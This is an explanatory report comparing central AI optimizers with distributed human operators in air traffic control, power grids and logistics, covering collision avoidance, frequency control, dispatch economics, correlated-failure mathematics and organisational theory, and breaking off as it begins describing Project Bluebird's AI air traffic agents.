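# Central AI coordination and distributed human judgment in airspace, power grids and logistics

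## Who decides what in airspace, power grids and logistics

Air traffic systems, power grids and logistics networks depend on many decisions that have to fit together. A late flight can reach another controller's airspace at a busy time, a power plant failure leaves the other plants on the network to make up the lost output, and a delayed train can block the platform for the next one. One way to coordinate these decisions is a central optimizer, a single system that takes in data from the whole network and computes a plan or recommendation for all its parts. The other is distributed judgment, in which many local operators each decide for one part of the network and see mainly that part. The local operators are sector controllers in air traffic, control-room operators in grids and dispatchers in logistics.

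Large networks such as airspace, power grids and logistics already combine central coordination with distributed human judgment. AI software that can plan for many parts of a network at once makes it possible to move more decisions to the center. This could change a network's efficiency, its resilience and how much control people keep over it. Which decisions could move depends on who makes them now and how quickly.

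### Airspace

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from Europe's air traffic organisation, describes three layers of protection against collisions. The outermost layer includes flow management, which plans routes and departure times hours ahead so that no part of the airspace is overloaded. The second layer, separation, keeps aircraft a required distance apart, minute by minute. The third, collision avoidance, is the last resort when the first two have failed.

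In the United States, the Command Center of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) manages national air traffic flow. When a storm cuts the number of landings an airport can handle, the Command Center can start a ground delay program, a procedure set out in the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*. Each inbound flight gets an arrival slot, and its departure time is set by subtracting the estimated flying time from that slot. The aircraft waits on the ground until then instead of circling near its destination. A ground stop, a blunter measure, keeps every flight that meets a given criterion on the ground and overrides all other flow measures. Air traffic controllers make these choices using experience and software analysis, according to Boldmethod's *What Pilots Should Know About ATC Delays*. They do not talk to pilots or separate aircraft, according to Aero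 Corner's *What Is a Ground Stop?*.

Controllers keep aircraft safely separated. Each watches one block of airspace, called a sector, and plans several minutes ahead. A supervisor decides when to split a busy sector or merge two quiet ones. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, report that supervisors have no integrated software to help with that choice. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, name controllers' ability to monitor traffic as the primary limit on airspace capacity, which partly explains the interest in automating some of their work.

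Collision avoidance runs on a unit aboard the aircraft. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2021) describes how the most common type, TCAS II, works. About once a second, the unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radio devices that reply with identity and altitude. It divides the distance to each aircraft by the closing speed to estimate the time until they are closest. For two jets ten nautical miles apart and closing at 1,000 knots, that is 36 seconds. The unit issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", when about 35 seconds remain at cruising altitude, or 15 seconds at the lowest altitudes where it gives advisories. To pick the direction, the software projects a climb and a descent, allows five seconds for the pilot to react, and normally selects whichever leaves more vertical distance. It then selects the gentlest maneuver that still leaves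 enough. If the other aircraft also has a unit, the two exchange messages to make their advisories compatible.

The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow an advisory from their aircraft's collision avoidance system even when a controller has just told them something else. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 after one crew followed the controller and the other followed its advisory.

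Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the current risk for jet transports at roughly one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. Traffic has grown eightfold since 1970, while the collision rate has fallen by a factor of nearly a hundred. They credit better air traffic control, training, procedures and onboard units, so the figure reflects their combined effect and cannot show how much each contributed.

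### Power grids

A power grid has almost no buffer, so supply has to match demand from moment to moment. The balance shows in the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 hertz in North America and drops when demand exceeds supply. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, describes what happens after a generator fails, as one does every day somewhere on a large grid.

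The spinning mass of the remaining generators releases some of its stored energy, which slows the fall in frequency. Governors, the speed controls on individual generators, sense the drop and raise output within milliseconds to seconds. At a typical setting, a frequency error of 3 hertz would call for a generator's full capability, so an error of 0.03 hertz calls for about 1% of it. Neither response involves a control room. If the frequency keeps falling, protective relays (automatic switches) disconnect preselected customers within fractions of a second or a few seconds. Other relays disconnect faulty or overloaded equipment.

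Governors stop the fall but do not bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. That task goes to the balancing authority, the organisation that matches supply and demand in one area. Its automatic generation control software collects readings every two to six seconds and computes an area control error. Without the small corrections for meter and clock errors, the formula is:

ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

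Here B, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, is the area's share of the joint duty to support frequency. In NERC's example, an area with a B of −50 has agreed to buy 300 megawatts but is drawing 310, and the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The extra 10 megawatts contribute −10 to the error and the high frequency contributes +5. The error is therefore −5, and the area should generate 5 megawatts more even though the frequency is slightly high. Each area can thus correct its own imbalance using the meters at its border and the shared frequency.

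The arrangement also shows that whether control is "central" depends on which network is meant. Automatic generation control is central for the plants inside one balancing area. In the eastern and western grids of North America, which have many balancing authorities, it is local at the scale of the whole grid. Texas and Quebec have one authority each, so control there is central for the whole grid.

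Economic dispatch, the choice of which power plants run and at what output, happens more slowly. Paganini (2023), in *Decentralization/centralization in controlling the Internet and the power grid*, describes it as a central optimization over minutes to hours that minimizes the cost of generation while meeting demand at every point and keeping every line within its limit. Electricity spreads over the available lines according to physical law rather than along a chosen route, so a sale between two companies can overload a line that neither of them considered. For this reason Paganini rules out leaving dispatch to pairwise deals. Rooftop solar panels and electric cars add more variables than a central dispatch can handle.

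Control-room engineers do much of the remaining work by hand. When a power line is close to its limit, they think of a remedy, such as switching a connection or shifting generation, and test it in a simulator.

### Logistics

In logistics, each railway, parcel firm or trucking company runs its own network and splits the work between an office and people on the spot. Planners set routes and crew schedules hours or days ahead, often with optimization software. Dispatchers adjust the plan when a truck breaks down or a crew member falls ill. Drivers decide what to do on the road and at the loading dock, where office staff see little of what happens.

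Each regional railway control center manages its own territory. Dispatchers change a train's speed, path or platform, within minutes after an accident and sometimes over a few hours for a temporary obstruction. Mussi and colleagues note that one local change can upset traffic across a dense network. Railways therefore have a reason to want to see beyond each center's territory. Swiss Federal Railways already uses software to monitor trains in real time and offer routing options. Rail operators are exploring two other arrangements. In one, software detects a problem, picks a remedy and carries it out, while supervisors adjust its priorities and delay thresholds. In the other, a dispatcher and an AI assistant both propose changes and check each other's proposals.

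### The decisions by time scale

| Time scale | Decision | Central or local | Machine or person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Governor changes a generator's output | Local | Machine |
| Fractions of a second to seconds | Relay disconnects customers as frequency falls | Local | Machine |
| Seconds | Truck driver brakes or steers | Local | Person |
| 15–35 seconds before closest approach | Onboard unit issues a collision advisory | Local | Machine; a pilot or autopilot flies it |
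| Minutes | Controller separates aircraft in a sector | Local | Person |
| 1–10 minutes | Generation control rebalances an area | Central to the area | Machine, with manual adjustments |
| Minutes to a few hours | Dispatcher reschedules trains | Regional | Person, with software |
| Minutes to hours | Economic dispatch sets plant output | Central | Machine, under operators' supervision |
| Up to 1–2 hours ahead | Supervisor splits or merges sectors | Local | Person |
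| Hours | Command Center delays or stops departures | Central | People, with software |
| Hours to days | Planners set vehicle routes and crew shifts | Central to the company | People and software |

The fastest grid decisions are automatic and local because a control center has little time to respond. In one disturbance that NERC plots, the western grid's frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after a generator failed. A control center that polls its meters every two to six seconds would get one to five sets of readings in that time, and would still have to compute a response and send it out. This job doesn't require AI, and ordinary control equipment does it. The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS II likewise runs on a large set of hand-written rules.

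Central control is most common for the slowest decisions in the table, and much of it predates recent AI. The cases where central control is still an open question are mostly decisions on a timescale of minutes to a few hours: aircraft separation, sector planning, train rescheduling and grid congestion. People make these decisions for limited areas, and there is just enough time for a central computer to be useful.

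### Central or local, machine or person

The last two columns of the table show where each decision is made and who or what makes it. Both central and local decisions can be made by people or machines, and all four combinations are in daily use. People at the FAA's Command Center make decisions centrally, while economic dispatch relies on a central optimizer. A collision-avoidance unit is a machine that decides for one aircraft, and a sector controller is a person who decides for one sector.

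A comparison of "central AI" with "local humans" changes both where decisions are made and whether people or machines make them. In an invented example, the average delay per flight is 20 minutes with separate human controllers, 14 with a human command center, 17 with a separate machine in each sector and 9 with a central optimizer. Someone who measured only the first and last would find a saving of 11 minutes and might credit AI with all of it. They could not tell that a human command center would have saved 6 of those minutes without any new machine, or that automation saves more at the center (5 minutes) than in the sectors (3 minutes).

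A fair test changes either where a decision is made or who or what makes it, but not both. Power grids suit such a test because the correction that restores frequency can come from "either manual or automated dispatch from a centralized control system", according to NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012). The decision is central in both cases. Aviation has a partial parallel aboard some Airbus models, where the autopilot can fly a resolution advisory that a pilot would otherwise fly by hand. By September 2021, about a third of A330s and of the A320 family operated with this function. A comparison that ignored aircraft age could mislead, because aircraft with the function tend to be newer.

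The comparison also needs to keep traffic or demand equal, along with each side's data, authority to act and available reserves. AI can also be distributed. Mussi and colleagues discuss designs in which separate AI agents manage separate control points and exchange messages, an option that many arguments about central AI leave out. People and software can also share decisions. For sector planning, Mussi and colleagues describe a scale that runs from software that recommends, through software that acts once a person consents, to full automation that people can only revise afterwards.

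### What robustness means

Robustness is a network's ability to keep losses small when something goes wrong. The loss from a single disturbance is the gap between normal and actual service, added up over time and measured, for example, in hours of delay or undelivered electricity. Average loss weights the loss from each possible disturbance by its probability. Worst loss is the largest loss from any disturbance in a stated set, so leaving the most damaging disturbances out of the set understates it. Recovery time runs from the disturbance until service is close to normal again.

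A network that loses one hour of service on fifty days a year has the same yearly loss as one with a single fifty-hour outage, but most hospitals would prefer the first.

A central optimizer can be a single point of failure, a component whose loss stops the whole system. Whether it is depends on the system's fallback, which is how it keeps running, usually at lower capacity, after losing its main coordinator. Spreading decisions over many units helps only so far, because several components can fail together for one shared reason, such as the same software fault. This is called common-cause failure. Air traffic controllers have a ground-based conflict alert that works independently of the collision-avoidance units aboard aircraft, but both get altitude from the same transponders. A 2006 collision over Mato Grosso, Brazil, involved a common-cause failure, though no AI or central optimizer.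 An Embraer jet's transponder had stopped working without the crew's knowledge. Two collision-avoidance units depended on that transponder, so the fault hid the jet from the unit on an oncoming Boeing 737 and also switched the Embraer's own unit to standby. The aircraft collided, and all 154 people on the Boeing died.

In a cascade, one failure overloads or disconnects other parts, which then fail too. A power line that carries too much current heats up and expands until a relay disconnects it, and the current shifts to neighboring lines that may be near their own limits. The main defense is slack, meaning capacity, time or distance kept in reserve for surprises. Grid operators, for instance, keep some running generators below full output and check that the network could lose any one element without overloading the rest.

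Spare capacity costs money, so a program that minimizes cost will reduce it unless someone makes a reserve a requirement. Reducing it isn't always reckless, because connected utilities can share reserves, whereas an isolated utility needs standby capacity equal to its largest unit. But the lines that connect utilities also carry disturbances between them.

### What oversight means

Oversight requires that a person can see what the system is doing, understand why, and overrule it in time. A screen full of live data lets them see what is happening but may not help with the other two. GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room, is meant to help operators understand. It gives them evidence for and against a range of options, whereas a simpler tool would offer one recommendation to accept or reject.

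An override is a person's decision to reject or change the system's recommendation, and making one takes time. Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose a line will disconnect in twelve minutes and a power plant needs eight to change its output. The operator then has four minutes to decide. If the software spends three of them computing, the operator has one minute left to read the recommendation, question it and find a better option, and will usually accept it.

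When a system has to respond within seconds, people must do most of their oversight in advance. Engineers choose a governor's settings long before a generator fails. Regulators have already decided that a resolution advisory takes precedence over the controller's instructions. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

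## Theoretical models of efficiency, local knowledge and correlated failure

Central planning saves money mainly by using the cheapest resource first, wherever it is in the network. A small hypothetical example of economic dispatch shows the size of the gain and what can go wrong.

### The gain from a joint plan

Two areas, A and B, each need 800 megawatts (MW) of power. A has a 1,200 MW plant that generates at $20 per megawatt-hour. B has a 500 MW plant at $30 and a 600 MW plant at $70. If each area supplies itself, A spends $16,000 an hour. B runs its cheaper plant at full output for $15,000 and takes the other 300 MW from the expensive plant for $21,000. Together they spend $52,000 an hour.

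Now a 300 MW line joins the areas, and one dispatcher plans for both. Output from A's plant rises to 1,100 MW, of which 300 MW goes to B, and B's expensive plant shuts down. Generation costs $22,000 in A and $15,000 in B, for a total of $37,000, 29% less than before. Each megawatt on the line replaces $70 power with $20 power. If the line were larger, the added capacity would save much less, because the next 100 MW would replace only $30 power, and A's plant would then be at full capacity.

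B's operator could not find this plan from B's own data, but the two operators could agree on the trade by telephone without a central optimizer, since any price between $20 and $70 leaves both areas better off. Phone calls work less well as the network grows. Twenty areas make 190 pairs that might need to talk, compared with 20 links to a center, and power sold between two areas also flows over lines that belong to others. The case for central computation therefore gets stronger as more areas affect each other. Some of the saving comes from the line connecting the areas and would exist without central computation.

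### How optimization removes slack

If the line fails, B has 500 MW running against 800 MW of demand, and relays start to disconnect customers. B's idle plant is large enough to fill the gap, but a cold plant can take hours to start. When the areas operated separately, that plant was already running at half its capacity, with 300 MW to spare. This spare capacity was a side effect of the inefficiency rather than insurance anyone had bought, and the joint plan removed it along with the inefficiency.

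B can keep the insurance and still import. If the expensive plant has a minimum output of 100 MW and can raise its output quickly once it is running, the cheapest plan that keeps it on costs $41,000 an hour.

| Plan | A's $20 plant | B's $30 plant | B's $70 plant | Cost per hour | B's shortfall if the line fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas run apart | 800 MW | 500 MW | 300 MW | $52,000 | No line to lose |
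| Joint plan, least cost | 1,100 MW | 500 MW | 0 | $37,000 | 300 MW |
| Joint plan with reserve | 1,100 MW | 400 MW | 100 MW | $41,000 | None once B's plants ramp up |

The reserve therefore costs $4,000 an hour and leaves $11,000 of the original $15,000 saving. Whether a cost-minimizing program would pay for it depends on how often the line fails. Suppose the idle plant takes two hours to start and each undelivered megawatt-hour costs customers $10,000. One line failure then costs $6 million. The reserve pays for itself only if the line fails more than once in 1,500 hours, or about every two months. If the line fails once a year, the reserve costs $35 million a year and prevents $6 million of damage, so a program that minimizes average cost would be right, by that measure, to leave the plant off.

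Grid operators require the network to survive the loss of any one element, so the dispatch program must hold reserves even when the average outcome favors running without them. The rule also helps because the failure rate in the calculation is a guess. If the line turns out to fail once a month, the same calculation favors holding the reserve.

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle studied this kind of fragility in a model forest, a grid of 32 by 32 squares that are each either empty or planted with a tree. A spark lands on one square. If that square has a tree, the tree burns along with every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. When trees are placed at random, yield rises with planting density until separate clusters join into one. Beyond that density, a single spark can burn most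 of the forest, and yield falls.

Carlson and Doyle then used a program to plant the trees one at a time, each where it would add most to the expected yield, given a map of where sparks were likely to land. Yields went above 0.9, at densities that would be ruinous in a random forest. The program did this by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks, with more of them where sparks were more likely.

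Carlson and Doyle named the result highly optimized tolerance. Such a forest withstands the hazards on the map very well but is extremely sensitive to design errors and to hazards that differ from the map. One tree in the wrong square lets a fire through a firebreak. If sparks begin to fall evenly over the whole grid, large fires become more common than small ones, because the largest unbroken blocks of trees stand where sparks used to be rare. A random forest is not sensitive to where the sparks fall. They list the power network among systems with this pattern, because it withstands most disturbances but can collapse after a small one. They also warn that their forest is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". It illustrates a mechanism, and B's idle plant is a small example of it.

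The forest had one designer, so it cannot show whether the fragility comes from optimizing or from optimizing centrally. Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011), in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, divided the land among separate owners, each of whom maximized the value of their own surviving trees minus the cost of planting them. A one-dimensional version can be worked out by hand. Take a row of N squares, with runs of k trees separated by single gaps. A spark destroys one run, so each tree burns with probability k/N. If planting costs a fraction c of a tree's value, a single owner of the whole row earns

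N × k/(k + 1) × (1 − k/N − c)

Longer runs waste fewer squares on gaps but lose more trees to each fire. The best run length is close to the square root of N(1 − c), or about 70 trees when N is 10,000 and c is one half. If every square has a different owner, each owner plants if their own tree is likely enough to survive, and ignores the added danger to neighbors. The runs then grow to thousands of trees.

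Less extreme divisions did much better. On a grid of 16,384 squares, with free planting and lightning that was not too concentrated, the total value fell only slightly until there were about 256 owners. At 4,096 owners it was close to zero. Up to about 1,024 owners, divided forests were sparser than undivided ones, because owners cut firebreaks along their borders to protect themselves from badly kept land next door. Neighbors sometimes shared a firebreak. Vorobeychik and colleagues had expected divided forests to be denser, since owners ignore the harm to others. The owners' firebreaks matched the lightning map less closely than a single planner's, which reduced the yield somewhat but also left the forest less exposed when the lightning moved.

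This result favors a moderate division of control, though not decisively. The simulation only approximates how the owners would settle, and it assumes they are selfish. Dispatchers at one railway share an employer, so they might avoid some of the losses in the simulated forest. They might also have less reason to guard against each other's failures, as the forest owners do with firebreaks.

Another option is to keep the central planner and change its goal. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman and Girvan made the forest's designer averse to large losses. Average yield fell somewhat, but disastrous fires became much rarer. Carlson and Doyle likewise describe accepting less than peak yield as a common engineering strategy. A central optimizer therefore need not be fragile if the people who set its objective give disasters enough weight. They still have to know which disasters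 are possible, and some of that knowledge is scattered among people on the spot.

### Hayek's argument about local knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against proposals to let a planning board run a whole economy. If one mind had all the relevant information, he wrote, finding the best plan would be a problem of pure logic. But nobody has it all. Much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which individuals pick up through their work. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling half-empty tramp steamers.

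Hayek gave two reasons why local knowledge doesn't reach a center. Statistics must lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may decide the case. Circumstances also keep changing, and production continues only because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in when another fails. He concluded that decisions that depend on such details should be left to "the man on the spot".

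Hayek also argued, in a part of the essay that people who cite it often leave out, that the man on the spot cannot decide well on local knowledge alone. He also needs to know how his decision fits into the wider system, and he can learn this in very condensed form from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economize without knowing why. In the dispatch example, one more megawatt of demand would cost $20 in A and $70 in B, where both the line and the cheaper plant are full. A factory manager in B who sees the $70 price has a reason to postpone a production run, and needs to know nothing about A. A central calculation produces the price in this example, and Hayek even granted that a single planner with all the data would have to work with numbers of this kind. A center can thus compute prices and leave people to act on them, an arrangement that is easy to miss when the choice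 is framed as "central" or "local".

The argument applies less strongly to these networks than to an economy, because radar and meters already send a center the positions of aircraft and the flows on power lines. The knowledge that stays local is more like the shipper's. A warehouse foreman knows that the night crew is short of people, an airline knows which delayed flight has a crew near its legal limit of hours, and a control-room engineer remembers that a certain switch tends to stick.

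### The reply that AI can move local knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, answer that AI can now move much of this knowledge to a center. They base this argument on a model of a firm with a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager works with an asset, such as a café, and puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. Whoever owns the asset can bargain for a larger share of the proceeds, and so has more reason to make an effort.

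Two numbers drive the result. The first, λ, is how many times more an extra unit of a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both assets together. The second, α, is the fraction of that effort's ordinary worth that the manager could realize without headquarters. Under central ownership the manager's incentive contains the term λ/6. Under local ownership the matching terms are 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying both by six gives the condition under which central ownership is sure to produce more:

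λ > 1 + 3α

If managers could realize a fifth of the value on their own, coordination has to make their effort at least 1.6 times as productive. Central ownership can still be better below that figure, because it also gives headquarters more reason to invest.

The model represents Hayek's case by assuming that the manager's knowledge cannot be transferred. A café without its manager's knowledge is then worthless to headquarters, so coordination brings no gain and local ownership always does better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI undermines this assumption in three ways. It makes written records usable, extracts know-how from traces such as transcripts and vehicle data, and finds patterns that no person had noticed. They reverse Hayek's example, suggesting that a retailer's data center may now hold more information about half-empty trucks than a local shopkeeper does.

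The model also covers a limit on attention. Headquarters can handle only K of its N assets at once, and for managers who are all alike the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten managers and α at one fifth, λ must exceed 6.2 if headquarters can handle two assets, but only 1.24 if it can handle all ten. This capacity may be the more important of the two channels for airspace and grids, where the data often reach the center already and the difficulty is using them within minutes.

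Long before modern AI, in the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies ran an expert system that told each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Baking cookies is fairly predictable work, though. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name conditions that still favor local decisions, including rare situations with little data, communication delays and unforeseen events. They expect such cases to account for a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

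The economist Avi Goldfarb objects in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could also move knowledge the other way, from headquarters to local owners. A local owner who gained headquarters' know-how in areas such as marketing and supply chains would need headquarters less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede the possibility but think that coordination would usually outweigh it. The railway equivalent of Goldfarb's case would be software that shows each regional dispatcher how a change will affect the next region. Dispatchers would then have the wider information that Hayek's man on the spot lacked, and would still make the decisions themselves.

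### What the reply leaves out

Simple counting suggests that a central system can gather more evidence about rare events than a person with long local experience, contrary to a common view, provided somebody records the events. If a fault occurs once every ten years in each of 100 airspace sectors, a controller who works in one sector for 30 years sees it about three times. A central system with complete logs receives ten cases a year. But if 99 cases out of 100 go unrecorded because controllers resolved them by telephone, the system receives only three in 30 years, no more than a single controller sees.

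Local work is especially poorly recorded when it succeeds. If a dispatcher notices that a driver sounds exhausted and swaps the shift, the database shows a normal delivery. A system trained on that database might learn that the route is safe and has time to spare. More sensors would capture the missing information only if someone already knew what to measure.

Researchers disagree about whether machines could acquire this sort of knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports an argument by Collins and Thorne that expert judgment in science depends on conversation within small, closed groups, which language models cannot currently reach. It also cites Budding's argument that language models can hold tacit knowledge in at least one technical sense. Control rooms resemble these closed groups in some respects, but air traffic centers record their radio and telephone traffic, so part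 of the obstacle there is access to the recordings. AI companies also disagree. Thinking Machines, for example, described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" in a statement that the Wall Street Journal reported and the blogger DBx (2026) reprinted.

The information a model gives its planner can determine the result. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, simulated economies with 150 sectors and compared a central planner with two kinds of market. On a scale that combined unmet demand, inequality, pollution and other harms, the planner's average loss was about 0.10, compared with 0.27 and 0.31 for the markets. Fernández Salguero lists the ways in which the design favored the planner. The planner had the full table of which sectors supply which, while the market firms did not use that table. In a typical run,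 41% of the sectors had no firm. The planner saw demand only with errors, but it still had much of the information that Hayek said a center could never have.

Reliance on AI may also reduce the supply of local knowledge. According to neosimbionte's summary in *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, a February 2026 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar assumes that people's efforts to solve their own problems also add a little to a common stock of knowledge. If AI advice becomes good enough, people stop making the effort and the stock can shrink. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, so no older people pass on what they know. The objection weakens the prediction of collapse, but a practical worry remains for central systems that learn from the records of local operators. Once the operators only carry out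 the plan, the records contain fewer of their own solutions.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model also leaves out failure. It compares the value that two arrangements produce, but has no term for a headquarters that stops working or for many sites that make the same error at once. Reliability theory covers both kinds of failure.

### The cost of a shared cause

Suppose an organisation keeps two backups for its central optimizer, and each fails to start 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time, or once in 10,000 attempts. Engineers usually doubt the independence. A simple correction, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all the components at once. A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, splits the total failure probability Q into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a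 common part, βQ. The chance that both backups fail is then approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q at 1% and β at one tenth, the common part is 0.1% and the independent part is 0.0081%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent backups.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two backups both fail | Three backups all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
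| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 20% | 0.206% | 0.200% |

The last column shows why adding more backups of the same kind is a poor defense. When the common share is one tenth, a third backup lowers the risk from 0.108% to 0.100%, while halving the common share lowers it to 0.059% without a third backup.

A common-cause share of one tenth is plausible for some equipment. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notices from six oil and gas installations. They suggest shares between 11% and 20% for valves, detectors and other safety equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier handbook. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, put the share at about 1% for motor-driven pumps failing to start at nuclear plants. Common-cause events at US nuclear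 plants also fell from 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, but the count alone cannot show whether this was due to better defenses or fewer failures of every kind.

Components share causes of failure when they have the same design, manufacturer, maintenance routine or location. Distance and separate management seem to help. In a preliminary NRC review of 341 common-cause events, only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. Using outwardly different components helps less than it appears to. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, motor-driven and steam-turbine-driven pumps failed from the same cause because both kinds had the same type of shaft packing.

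All these figures describe hardware, but researchers have also measured how often separately written programs and different AI models share faults. Ma and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of failure. The first is when duplicate copies of a program fail together, which the beta factor can describe. The second is when a single digital control system fails and disables many different components. Extra copies of those components would not help, since they would all depend on the same controller. Twenty-two control rooms that follow one optimizer are exposed to this second kind of failure unless they can run without the optimizer.

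### Equal averages and unequal disasters

Correlated failures can make the worst day much worse without changing the average loss. If 100 separately run delivery areas each fail on 1% of days, and each loses one unit of service when it fails, the network loses an average of one unit a day. If a single system runs all 100 areas, and it also fails on 1% of days but stops every area when it does, the average loss is still one unit a day, but the network loses 100 units on each day the system fails.

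If the areas fail independently, five or more fail together about once in 290 days, and ten or more on fewer than one day in ten million. Under the single system, all 100 fail together three or four times a year, and the standard deviation of the daily loss is ten times as large as with independent failures.

The same result follows if the areas stay separate but install identical software with a hidden fault. A weaker form follows if their staff learned the job from the same manual. Human judgment is distributed in location and authority, but people's errors are correlated whenever they share training, forecasts or habits.

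The effect has an exact expression when people's estimates are averaged. Say n dispatchers each forecast tomorrow's peak demand, and a planner takes the mean. Each forecast has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum is the n separate variances plus a term for each ordered pair, nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

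More people shrink the second term but leave the first untouched. Setting the result equal to σ²/m, the variance for m independent judges, gives the effective number

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

By this formula, 22 judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth about three independent judges (22/7.3), and a thousand are worth only 3.3. The formula can still overstate the group's accuracy, because it assumes that the errors average out to zero. If everyone relies on a forecast that is 5% too low, their mean estimate will also be 5% too low, however many people contribute.

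Sector controllers and train dispatchers each decide for one area and do not usually average their judgments. The same formula then gives the variance of the average loss per area, with r as the correlation between the areas' losses. So correlation still determines how often many areas have large losses at the same time.

The formula implies that a central optimizer forecasts better than the 22 dispatchers' average only if its error variance is below about a third of a single dispatcher's. If it only matches their average but its errors are unrelated to theirs, averaging the two forecasts halves the error variance, so the human forecasts are still useful. That benefit shrinks if the dispatchers see the optimizer's forecast before making their own.

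### Who should hold authority

The sociologist Charles Perrow framed these tensions as a dilemma about organisations. *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies systems by how tightly coupled they are and how complex their interactions are. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads quickly from one part to the next, with little slack to absorb it. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not intend and operators cannot readily see.

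Perrow argued that tight coupling calls for central control because there is no time for discussion and everyone must carry out a prepared response. Complex interactions call for local control because only people close to the trouble can work out what is happening and improvise. A system with both properties needs both kinds of control at once, which Perrow thought no organisation could supply. He concluded that some accidents in such systems were a normal product of their structure, with nuclear power plants as the leading example. He classed power grids and railways as tightly coupled but fairly predictable, and therefore suited to central control.

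An optimizer can change where a network falls in this scheme. The joint dispatch plan tightened the coupling between A and B by shutting down the spare plant, and a plan that covers more areas creates more ways for them to affect each other. Reserves and longer margins between trains loosen the coupling. But Perrow's categories are hard to measure, and almost any system can look complex after an accident.

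Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and colleagues doubted that the dilemma was as strict as Perrow thought. From the 1980s they studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which ran hazardous operations with few serious accidents. These included US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a California utility's power grid. On a carrier, rank determines who decides during routine work. When flight operations become intense, decisions pass to whoever has the relevant skill, and even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. In certain emergencies, the crew follows a drill in which everyone has a fixed role. Authority moves between the centre and the deck, so central and local control don't have to operate at the same time.

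The carriers show that such shifts are possible, but they are weaker evidence about how often the shifts prevent accidents, because the researchers chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones that failed. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined near-accidents with US nuclear weapons and found a history closer to Perrow's account, even in organisations that put great effort into safety. Carriers also have large crews who train constantly, which is an expensive form of slack.

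When a central optimizer makes the routine decisions, authority can shift to local operators only if someone recognizes that the situation is no longer routine and the operators still have the time and practice to take over. The carrier crews had practice because they did the work every day.

The organisational psychologist Karl Weick explained how people can act separately in a crisis without getting in each other's way. They first have to absorb the same assumptions, through training and shared stories, so that each can predict what the others will do. This is a form of centralization, of assumptions, that happens before the crisis. It also raises r, the correlation between their errors. If common training moves r from 0.1 to 0.3, the 22 dispatchers coordinate better in any emergency the training covered, but their averaged judgment becomes only as good as that of about three independent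 people, down from about seven.

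## Simulations and software tests of AI coordinators

Before an AI coordinator controls a real network, researchers can measure how well it plans and how often its errors coincide with those of the system that should catch them. The theory leaves both quantities open. The most detailed tests of planning come from British air traffic control and a series of power-grid competitions.

### Project Bluebird

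Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control. It builds software agents that do a sector controller's work, telling aircraft when to climb, descend and turn so that they stay apart. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no system in service makes these decisions. Current tools point out possible conflicts, and the controller decides how to resolve them.

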